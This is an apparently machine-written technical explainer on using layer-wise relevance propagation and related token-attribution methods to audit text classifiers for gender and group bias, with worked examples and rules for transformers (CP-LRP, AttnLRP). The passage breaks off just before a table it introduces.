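# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a measure of fairness in text classifiers

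## Text classifiers, token attributions and fairness measures

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts with the network's score for a class and passes it back through the layers until each input word has a share of it. Researchers who audit text classifiers use these shares to assess whether a prediction relied on words that indicate gender, race, religion or nationality.

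*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this kind of task with an invented biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The classifier is not given the sentence with her job title. It has to predict her occupation from the rest of the text, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in patient support, diabetes and weight loss surgery. Suppose the text also mentioned a nursing course and the classifier predicted "nurse". Most nurses are women, so a classifier could make many correct predictions from the pronoun alone, and the label would not show whether "nursing" or "she" drove this one.

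Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, ran LRP on an occupation classifier for biographies. They had deliberately skewed its training data so that every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. In the biographies of female nurses, "she" and "nursing" each scored 0.3 on a normalised scale. In those of male nurses, "he" scored −0.3, so it counted against the label, and the classifier identified none of the male nurses in the test set. When they replaced names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones, "nurse" and "nursing" scored highest and no pronoun ranked near the top.

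### From words to a class score

Most classifiers in this literature are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Researchers often fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small transformers, by training them further on labelled examples of one task.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of several hundred numbers for each. This list is the token's embedding. A stack of layers then rewrites the lists one layer at a time. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query with each key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and gives each token the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form, with d for the length of a key:

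A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

This is how the vector for "graduated" can encode that the graduate was a "she". A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The layer adds the old vector to the new one around both steps and applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a common mean and spread.

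A final linear layer converts a summary vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a "toxic" logit 1.39 higher than the "non-toxic" one gives "toxic" a probability of 0.80.

The logit is not a plain sum of word scores. The attention weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on every number in the vector. Because the model does not record each word's contribution, any method that presents the logit as a sum of word scores has to choose how to divide it among the words.

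### Attribution after the fact

An attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to one output. A post-hoc method computes these scores after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, for instance with one network that selects a few words and a second that takes only those words as input.

Attention weights, which many people have used as token attributions, describe only how the model mixes the tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that they leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the residual connections, which carry old vectors forward.

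Leave-one-out is the most direct approach. Remove token i, run the model again and record the change:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f may be a logit or a probability. Studying a language model by erasing parts of its input goes back at least to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which applied erasure to words, phrases and internal units. "Remove" can mean deleting the token or replacing it with a neutral mask, and the two can give different numbers.

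Leave-one-out can mismeasure the effect of gender words, because a biography usually marks gender several times. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to its score if the text contains "she" or "her". When both words are present, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of zero. If the model instead adds 0.7 only when both words are present, removing either lowers the score by 0.7, and the two attributions add up to twice what the pair contributed. LRP avoids this double counting because it imposes conservation, which means the attributions must add up to the score.

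Gradient×Input takes another route. The gradient of a class score S with respect to an input value xᵢ is the rate at which S changes when xᵢ changes slightly. The attribution multiplies the two:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

A token has several hundred input values, so its Gradient×Input score is usually the sum or mean of the products over the embedding. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the method as treating the network as linear. In a linear model, Gradient×Input and leave-one-out (with removed tokens set to zero) agree exactly. In a transformer they can differ a lot, because the gradient at the current input may poorly predict the effect of removing a word.

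Gradients are attractive because they need less computation than leave-one-out, which takes a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every token. The median biography in *Bias in Bios* has 72 tokens and the test set has 99,335 biographies, so a full leave-one-out audit would take roughly seven million forward passes. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, timed both methods on comments that mention race. On BERT, Gradient×Input took 0.025 seconds per text and leave-one-out (which they call Occlusion) took 0.330. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the times were 0.236 and 4.204 seconds. Running the shortened texts in parallel would make leave-one-out faster but wouldn't reduce the computation.

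Wang and colleagues did not time LRP, but it takes relatively little compute. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a basic version of LRP is equivalent to Gradient×Input with an altered gradient at the nonlinear functions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describe the same approach for transformers, which is to change the backward rule at a few kinds of layer, run standard automatic differentiation once, and multiply by the input.

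### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

An attribution can look right and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The equivalent in a bias audit would be a heat map that highlights "patient support" when the model had actually relied on "she", which would lead the auditor to approve a model that the audit was meant to catch.

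Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already knew how the model made its predictions would not need the explanation. Agreement with rationales, the words that annotators marked as reasons for a label, therefore measures only plausibility. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

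The usual substitute for human judgement is deletion. If an attribution ranks some words as important, removing them should hurt the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, define two such tests. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class and r the set of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

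sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.90. Without "she" and "nursing", the probability drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those two words, it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, despite the name. Because the test removes the words together, it can detect redundant pronouns that leave-one-out misses.

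Both numbers depend on how many words go into r. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) therefore averages over several cut-offs. The procedure comes from image classification, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) destroyed image regions in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and tracked the class score. For text, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Conventions vary, and Brandl and colleagues report an AOPC for sufficiency in which higher is better.

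On movie reviews, methods ranked differently on plausibility and faithfulness in the benchmark. Attention weights agreed best with the human rationales, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the text. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129. Random scores got 0.259 for agreement and 0.058 for comprehensiveness, so LIME looked barely better than chance on agreement.

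AOPC also has a defect that affects comparisons between a biased model and a debiased one. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, take two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the correct attributions are the weights. Even with these attributions, the first model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90, only because the second relies on fewer inputs. The gap is larger in trained networks. On one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Without this step, a debiased model may have a lower AOPC because its explanations use more words, even though they are just as faithful.

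### Two ways to measure unfairness

Group fairness compares how well a classifier works for different groups, using measures such as accuracy, the false positive rate (for example, the share of harmless comments flagged as toxic) or the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments missed). In *Bias in Bios*, a classifier that only recorded which words occur in a biography recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier found. For more than two groups, Wang and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average over groups. This sum equals the gap when there are two groups but is usually larger when there are three, so their figures for religion (Christian, Muslim, Jewish) are not directly comparable with those for gender.

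Individual unfairness can be measured on a single text by swapping the sensitive tokens, the words that mark a social group, and checking how much the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues take the class that the model predicts for the original text and compute the absolute difference between its probability for that text and its average probability over the swapped versions.

For example, a comment that names Muslims gets a toxicity probability of 0.80. The same comment gets 0.60 when it names Christians and 0.64 when it names Jews. The average of the two swapped versions is 0.62, so individual unfairness is |0.80 − 0.62| = 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all three versions as toxic, so this unfairness would not affect any error rate. Averaging can also hide differences between versions. If the swapped versions had scored 0.95 and 0.65, their mean would be 0.80 and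 the measured unfairness would be zero.

Individual and group measures of fairness can move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on comments about race, then repeated the training with added copies of the comments in which the group terms were swapped. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the disparity in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

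### Encoding, reliance and unequal performance

When people call a classifier biased, they may mean that it encodes group information, that its predictions rely on that information, or that it performs worse for some groups. LRP is directly relevant only to reliance, which can be measured by how much of a prediction LRP attributes to sensitive tokens.

A model encodes group membership if someone could recover it from the model's internal vectors. The standard check is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the group from those vectors. Brandl and colleagues froze their occupation classifiers and probed them for gender on biographies from other professions. Probes predicted gender with 93.2 per cent accuracy from the ordinary model and 65.4 per cent from the model trained on gender-neutral text, the lowest of all. But the gender-neutral model had the largest gap between men and women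 in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), at 4.2 points against 2.0 for the ordinary model. I would not rely on that ordering, because it comes from 1,000 test biographies and reverses on the validation set, where the gap is 1.0 points for the gender-neutral model and 4.7 for the ordinary one.

 That instability is itself informative: removing gender from a model's internal vectors did not reliably narrow the gap.

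A model can encode gender in its vectors without relying on it to compute the class score. Swapping tests give the most direct evidence of reliance. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and exchanged the gendered words in their test biographies, the predicted occupation changed in 4.6 to 12.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They caution that the swap shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, but a person of the other gender might have written a different biography.

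A classifier can perform unequally for men and women even when the obvious gender words are removed. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles, the gaps between men and women shrank, but for some occupations they stayed large. A separate classifier could still guess the subject's gender from the remaining text with 65.5 to 68.2 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50, because of words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". Their occupation classifier also put attention on "women" even for occupations with little or no gap. Attention weights are weak evidence of reliance, for the reasons above, but a model can use gender without creating a gap if doing so reduces accuracy equally for both groups or for neither.

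## How relevance is passed back through a network

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels in an image counted for or against a class. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applied it to text for the first time, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics such as medicine and space.

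### Conservation and the basic rule

The procedure starts from one class. The logit of that class becomes the relevance of its output neuron (a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes), and the other classes get zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of everything it receives from above. Conservation requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

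f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Here j runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) call this a particularly strong form of conservation, since several other attribution methods require only that the input scores add up to the output.

Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is distributed. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, and they warn that some of these formulas are meaningless. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so an input that counted against the class appears to support it.

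The basic rule keeps the signs. Suppose neuron j computes a weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ and applies an activation function to it. The contribution of input i to that sum is xᵢwᵢⱼ. If each input's share is to be proportional to its contribution, it must equal k·xᵢwᵢⱼ for some constant k, and the shares add up to Rⱼ only if k = Rⱼ / zⱼ. Hence:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

Rᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that input i gets from neuron j. At the activation function itself, relevance passes through unchanged.

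### A network with three words

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent, and all three words are present. The activation function is ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

h₁ = ReLU(1·she + 3·nursing) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(2·she − 2·nursing + 1·the) = 1

nurse logit = h₁ + h₂ = 5

The logit is the unweighted sum of h₁ and h₂, so h₁ gets a relevance of 4 and h₂ gets 1. "She" contributes 1 to h₁ and "nursing" contributes 3, so they receive 1 and 3 of its relevance. The contributions to h₂ are 2, −2 and 1, which add up to its relevance of 1, so the shares are also 2, −2 and 1.

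| Word | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance | Fall in logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| nursing | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Relevance adds up to the logit, as it should. But "she" has a relevance of 3, and deleting it lowers the logit by only 2. Without "she", h₁ falls from 4 to 3. The sum inside h₂ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but ReLU cuts it off at zero, so h₂ falls by only 1. Deleting "she" therefore lowers the score by 40 per cent, not by the 60 per cent an auditor might expect from its share of the relevance.

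### Positive and negative relevance

Positive relevance marks evidence for the chosen class, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. A word can supply both, but its final score shows only the sum. "Nursing", for example, gets 3 through h₁ and −2 through h₂, for a final score of 1. The sign also depends on how the neuron affects the class score. If a neuron counts against "nurse", a word that raises its activation gets negative relevance through that neuron.

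Deletion experiments give some support to reading positive relevance as evidence for a class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Arras and colleagues took the newsgroup posts with at least 100 tokens and deleted words in order of their relevance to the true topic. In posts that the network had classified correctly, deleting the most relevant words first reduced accuracy faster than deleting words at random or by squared gradient. In misclassified posts, deleting the words with the lowest relevance raised accuracy. Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot identify words that count against a class.

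A word's relevance can also change sign with its context. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) explained the outputs of a network that graded sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. For the class "very negative", "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "funny". This is how negation should work, but the evidence is a set of example sentences.

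A word can have a positive score for one class without favouring that class over the others. If "she" added 3 to both the "nurse" and "surgeon" logits, it wouldn't change which of the two was more probable. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by explaining the difference between two logits.

### Why the basic rule equals Gradient×Input

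In the worked network, a slight increase in "she" raises h₁ at a rate of 1 and h₂ at a rate of 2, so the gradient of the logit with respect to "she" is 3. Multiplying this by the input value of 1 gives 3, which is the relevance of "she". The gradient is 3 − 2 = 1 for "nursing" and 1 for "the", and multiplying by the input gives the relevance of these words too.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that this holds in general for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. The argument works down from the output, where relevance equals the logit and the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = hⱼ · ∂f/∂hⱼ. An active ReLU neuron has hⱼ = zⱼ, so the activation cancels out of the basic rule:

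Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · hⱼ · ∂f/∂hⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂hⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Inactive neurons contribute nothing to either calculation, because their activation and the slope of ReLU are both zero. The layer below therefore has the same property, as does every layer down to the input. If the network has no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), the scores also add up to the logit, because doubling every input then doubles the output.

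The newsgroup network used only linear layers, ReLU and a step that picks the largest value, so its LRP scores were the same as Gradient×Input scores, apart from small corrections. The comparison with squared gradients is therefore evidence for keeping the gradient's sign and multiplying by the input, but not for preferring LRP to Gradient×Input.

In models that count words, multiplying by the input can give a word a high relevance score because one document repeats it many times. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, also explained a linear classifier whose inputs were weighted word frequencies. "She" was among its twenty most relevant words for the medicine topic, and they traced the high score to a single test post that contained the word 18 times. On its own, the ranking looks like a gender association.

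The equivalence also means that LRP, like gradients, passes nothing back through an inactive ReLU neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues stress that such a neuron can carry information by staying inactive. If "she" is missing from the example text, the sum inside h₂ is −1, and "nursing" keeps it below zero. No relevance reaches "nursing" through h₂, although deleting the word would switch h₂ on. Similarly, a pronoun that counts against a class only by switching a neuron off gets no negative relevance.

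LRP and Gradient×Input give different results when the activation function is smooth. BERT uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so Gradient×Input would turn one unit of relevance at the function's output into 1.29 units at its input. LRP passes back exactly one unit. Ali and colleagues show that attention and layer normalisation also break conservation under Gradient×Input and need their own rules.

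### Biases and the epsilon rule

Most trained networks have biases. With a bias bⱼ, the weighted sum becomes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and the inputs no longer account for all of it. Under the basic rule, they receive:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

The bias absorbs the rest. If bⱼ and zⱼ have opposite signs, the inputs receive more than Rⱼ in total.

Suppose the example text does not contain "the" and h₂ has a bias of 1 instead. The logit is still 5, but "she" gets 3, "nursing" gets 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. Both newsgroup papers divide the bias equally among a neuron's inputs, which would give "she" 3.5 and "nursing" 1.5. The scores would then add up to 5, but the added relevance has nothing to do with either word. For the film reviews, Arras and colleagues let the biases absorb relevance by default. The 2025 paper does the same, and suggests checking an implementation by setting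 all biases to zero and confirming that the token scores add up to the logit.

The relevance that biases absorb can be what matters in an audit. The model in the earlier example adds 0.7 to its score if the text contains "she" or "her". A ReLU network could compute this as 0.7 − 0.7·ReLU(1 − she − her). When either pronoun is present, the ReLU outputs zero and the whole 0.7 comes from the output bias. Both pronouns then get zero relevance, even if the text contains only one of them and deleting it would remove the full 0.7. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this kind of failure saturation and notes that Gradient×Input does not solve it. A report of token scores should therefore also state how much relevance the biases absorbed.

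Another difficulty is the division by zⱼ. If the contributions to a neuron were 2, −2 and 0.01 and its relevance were 1, the basic rule would give the first two inputs about 200 and −200. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The stabiliser absorbs relevance too. Without a bias, a neuron with a positive sum passes on the fraction zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), so neurons whose contributions nearly cancel lose the most. With ε = 1 at the hidden neurons of the worked network, h₁ passes on 80 per cent of its relevance and h₂ only 50 per cent. The relevance of "she" falls from 3 to 1.8, and that of "nursing" rises from 1 to 1.4. The early text papers used much smaller values of ε, 0.01 and 0.001. Arras and colleagues noted in 2025 that software that computes the basic rule as Gradient×Input needs no stabiliser,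 because it never performs the division.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

Bach and colleagues also proposed separating the positive contributions to a neuron from the negative ones. With ⁺ and ⁻ for the positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ for their sums:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that this version, often called the z⁺ rule, is identical to another published method, Excitation Backprop.

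The gamma rule, a milder alternative, replaces each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺, which enlarges the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), setting γ = 0 is equivalent to Gradient×Input and typically gives noisy explanations, while larger values bring the scores closer to Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across all orders in which the words could be added to the text.

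Applied to the worked network, these rules give different answers:

| Method | she | nursing | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 3.70 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.71 | 5.00 |
| Positive only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 5.00 |
| Shapley value | 2.33 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 5.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

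The basic rule ranks "she" first, with three times the relevance of "nursing". The positive-only rule nearly reverses this, because it ignores the −2 that "nursing" contributed to h₂. Both rules satisfy conservation and are applied to the same model, so an audit that reports LRP scores without naming the rule is hard to interpret. A small γ gives scores close to the Shapley values here, but the positive-only rule, which is the limit as γ grows, overshoots them.

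One practical reason to avoid the positive-only rule for text is that it can never produce a negative score when it starts from a positive logit. Brandl and colleagues found that "he" counted against "nurse", which this rule could not have shown. The epsilon rule has worked well on language, according to the 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues, whereas rules that favour positive contributions have done better on images, particularly in convolutional layers.

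### One score per token

In the worked network each word was a single number. In a real classifier it is an embedding, and LRP assigns relevance to every dimension of it: 300 per word in the newsgroup network, 60 in the film review network and 768 per token in the base version of BERT. The token's score is the sum:

Rₜ = Σᵢ Rᵢ,ₜ

where t is the token's position and i runs over the dimensions. If a token had three dimensions with relevance 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, its score would be 0.6. The sum of the absolute values would be 1.6, which loses the sign and no longer fits into the total. A mean over dimensions keeps the ranking of the tokens but not the total. Since relevance is additive, the score of a word that the tokeniser has split into pieces is the sum over its pieces, and the score of a group of words is the sum over the group.

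Summing relevance across the dimensions of a word vector discards information, because a score near zero can come from large positive and negative values that cancel. In their 2017 newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues represented each post as a sum of its word vectors weighted by relevance, then classified the posts by their nearest neighbours. The best accuracy for their main network was 78.5 per cent with one relevance score per word and 80.8 per cent with a separate score for each dimension.

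## Relevance rules for attention and layer normalisation

In transformers, attention and layer normalisation stop Gradient×Input scores from adding up to the logit. Ali and colleagues calculated how much relevance is gained or lost at each step, then replaced both with linear steps that conserve it.

Their calculation treats Gradient×Input as if it were an LRP rule. Let x be the numbers that enter a layer, y the numbers that leave it and f the class score. The chain rule for gradients then gives:

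R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

A layer conserves relevance if the relevance scores of its inputs x add up to those of its outputs y. If they don't, contributions that pass through that layer count for too much or too little in the final token scores.

### Where Gradient×Input gains and loses relevance

An attention head gives token j the weighted average yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where pᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token i. (Ali and colleagues treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer.) Each token enters this formula twice. Its vector xᵢ goes into the average, and it also helps to set the weights through its matching score qᵢⱼ, the product of its key with token j's query. Gradient×Input counts both effects, and it also counts the effect of the query token x′ⱼ on the weights. The totals are:

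Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂yⱼ

The last term is the error. It contains the attention-weighted covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, which is rarely zero because the model computes the scores from those vectors. Ali and colleagues state the equation for inputs centred on zero, but this assumption is unnecessary because the general expression in their appendix simplifies to the same covariance.

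Gradient×Input can assign an attention head's inputs more relevance in total than the class score it should explain. Suppose a head with one-number embeddings updates "graduated" (embedding 1) by attending to "she" (1.10) and "the" (0), and each matching score is the product of the two embeddings. The scores are 1.10 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.82. If this output is the class score, Gradient×Input assigns 1.05 to "she" and 0.23 to "graduated". The total is 1.28, more than one and a half times the class score.

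Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. Without its learned scale and shift, it computes:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / √(ε + Var[x])

The small constant ε prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the stabiliser in the epsilon rule. Ali and colleagues show that under Gradient×Input:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε / (ε + Var[x]) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, Gradient×Input passes about 1/100,000 of the relevance back through layer normalisation. This is because the sum of Gradient×Input scores measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow by the same percentage, and layer normalisation cancels that change except for a tiny effect from ε.

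BERT normalises after adding the old vector to the new one, so all relevance must pass through the normalisation step. Individual token scores need not be near zero even when the total is, because the total can split at the addition into, say, 5 for the old vector and −5 for the new one, and both parts are propagated further back. A Gradient×Input heat map may therefore look ordinary although its total no longer reflects the logit. Ali and colleagues found that, on an image transformer that classified handwritten digits, the totals were almost anticorrelated with the scores they were supposed to explain.

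### CP-LRP: freezing the weights and the scale

CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation, removes both problems by treating some of the numbers from the forward pass as constants. Once the attention weights pᵢⱼ are constants, the head is a linear layer and the basic rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

The query token gets nothing. In the example, "she" receives the full 0.82 and "graduated" receives zero.

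For layer normalisation, the constant is the factor α = 1/√(ε + Var[x]). What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear. Input i has a weight of α(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) in output j, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The α cancels:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N)] · R(yⱼ)

The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the inputs receive relevances of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5, which add up to 1.

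Ali and colleagues describe N as the number of tokens in the text. This is wrong for BERT-type models, which normalise each token's vector separately, so N is the number of features in that vector. The layer formula in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) fits this reading. It has one learned scale for every normalised element, which would make little sense for tokens, since texts vary in length. If the rule is coded by hand with N as the number of tokens, it would move relevance from one word to another at every normalisation, instead of only within each word's own vector.

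In practice nobody has to code it. For linear steps the basic rule equals Gradient×Input, so it is enough to make the software treat the right numbers as constants. In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, the command is `detach()`:

```
weights = softmax(scores).detach()
out = weights @ values

scale = sqrt(var + eps).detach()
out = (x - mean) / scale
```

The altered code leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and the auditor runs Gradient×Input on it. On sentences from SST-2, a set of short film review excerpts, this took Ali and colleagues 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient×Input, because the software skips part of the gradient. The token scores added up to nearly the class score, and Ali and colleagues attributed the small remaining gaps to the model's bias terms.

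Because CP-LRP freezes the attention weights, it shows which tokens supplied the content of the average but not why the head gave them weight. If a pronoun only steers attention towards "nursing" and adds nothing to the average itself, it gets no relevance through that head. A score of zero for "she" under CP-LRP therefore does not rule out that the model relies on the word.

### Which of the two rules matters more

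Ali and colleagues tested the rules separately. In their activation test, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, then restored the original tokens in order of relevance, highest first. They recorded the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. In a second test, they removed tokens in order of absolute relevance, lowest first, and measured how far the logits moved, where less movement is better.

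| Rules | SST-2, activation | Hate tweets, activation | IMDB, activation | SST-2, removal | Hate tweets, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .640 | .673 | 3.97 | 9.12 |
| Gradient×Input | .847 | .772 | .920 | 2.10 | 6.69 |
| Attention rule only | .855 | .797 | .911 | 2.02 | 6.43 |
| Normalisation rule only | .907 | .829 | .935 | 1.78 | 5.02 |
| Both | .908 | .838 | .939 | 1.56 | 4.88 |

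The normalisation rule produces most of the improvement. On SST-2, it accounts for nearly all of the gain in the activation test, and the attention rule adds only .001. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the attention rule on its own made the explanations slightly worse than plain Gradient×Input. The attention rule helped more in the removal test on SST-2, where adding it to the normalisation rule cut the error from 1.78 to 1.56, about two fifths of the total improvement.

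All the rows in a column explain the same model, so the problem with comparing deletion scores across models does not arise. However, Ali and colleagues trained transformers that started from BERT's embeddings, and their SST-2 model classified 81.3 per cent of the test sentences correctly. The gains may differ for the fully pre-trained classifiers that fairness audits usually examine.

### AttnLRP: relevance for the attention weights

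AttnLRP also passes relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It handles layer normalisation as CP-LRP does, and Achtibat and colleagues show that this treatment follows from a Taylor expansion around zero. Its new rules are for products and softmax.

When a model multiplies N numbers, each factor gets an equal share:

Rᵢ = R / N

The justification is that a product is zero as soon as any factor is zero, so no factor deserves more credit than another. Shapley values with zero as the baseline give the same answer. (When a model multiplies three factors in pairs, though, the shares depend on the order of multiplication.) For the product of attention weights A and values V, with output O, the rule becomes:

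R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

Here p runs over the features of the value vectors, and the values get the matching sum over j. Without the 2 in the denominator, the weights and values would each receive the full relevance, and the total would double.

The attention weights then hold relevance, which has to go back through softmax to the matching scores. Let x be the matching scores, s the resulting weights and R the relevance of those weights. Achtibat and colleagues replace softmax with its linear approximation at x:

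sⱼ = Σᵢ (∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ + bⱼ

The constant bⱼ is whatever the linear part fails to account for. The derivative is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) when i = j and −sⱼsᵢ otherwise. Dividing relevance in proportion to the terms of the linear part gives:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Arras and colleagues noted in 2025 that AttnLRP's softmax rule is Gradient×Input for that layer, and proposed a simpler and faster implementation of the method based on a modified gradient. The product rule can be implemented this way too, because halving the gradient at every two-factor product halves the relevance.

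In the example with "graduated", AttnLRP splits the 0.82 into 0.41 for the value of "she" and 0.41 for its attention weight. Softmax passes on 1.10 × (0.41 − 0.75 × 0.41) = 0.11 from the attention weight's 0.41, half to "she" as the key and half to "graduated" as the query. The following table includes the Shapley values and the fall in the output when an embedding is set to zero as references. The figures are rounded.

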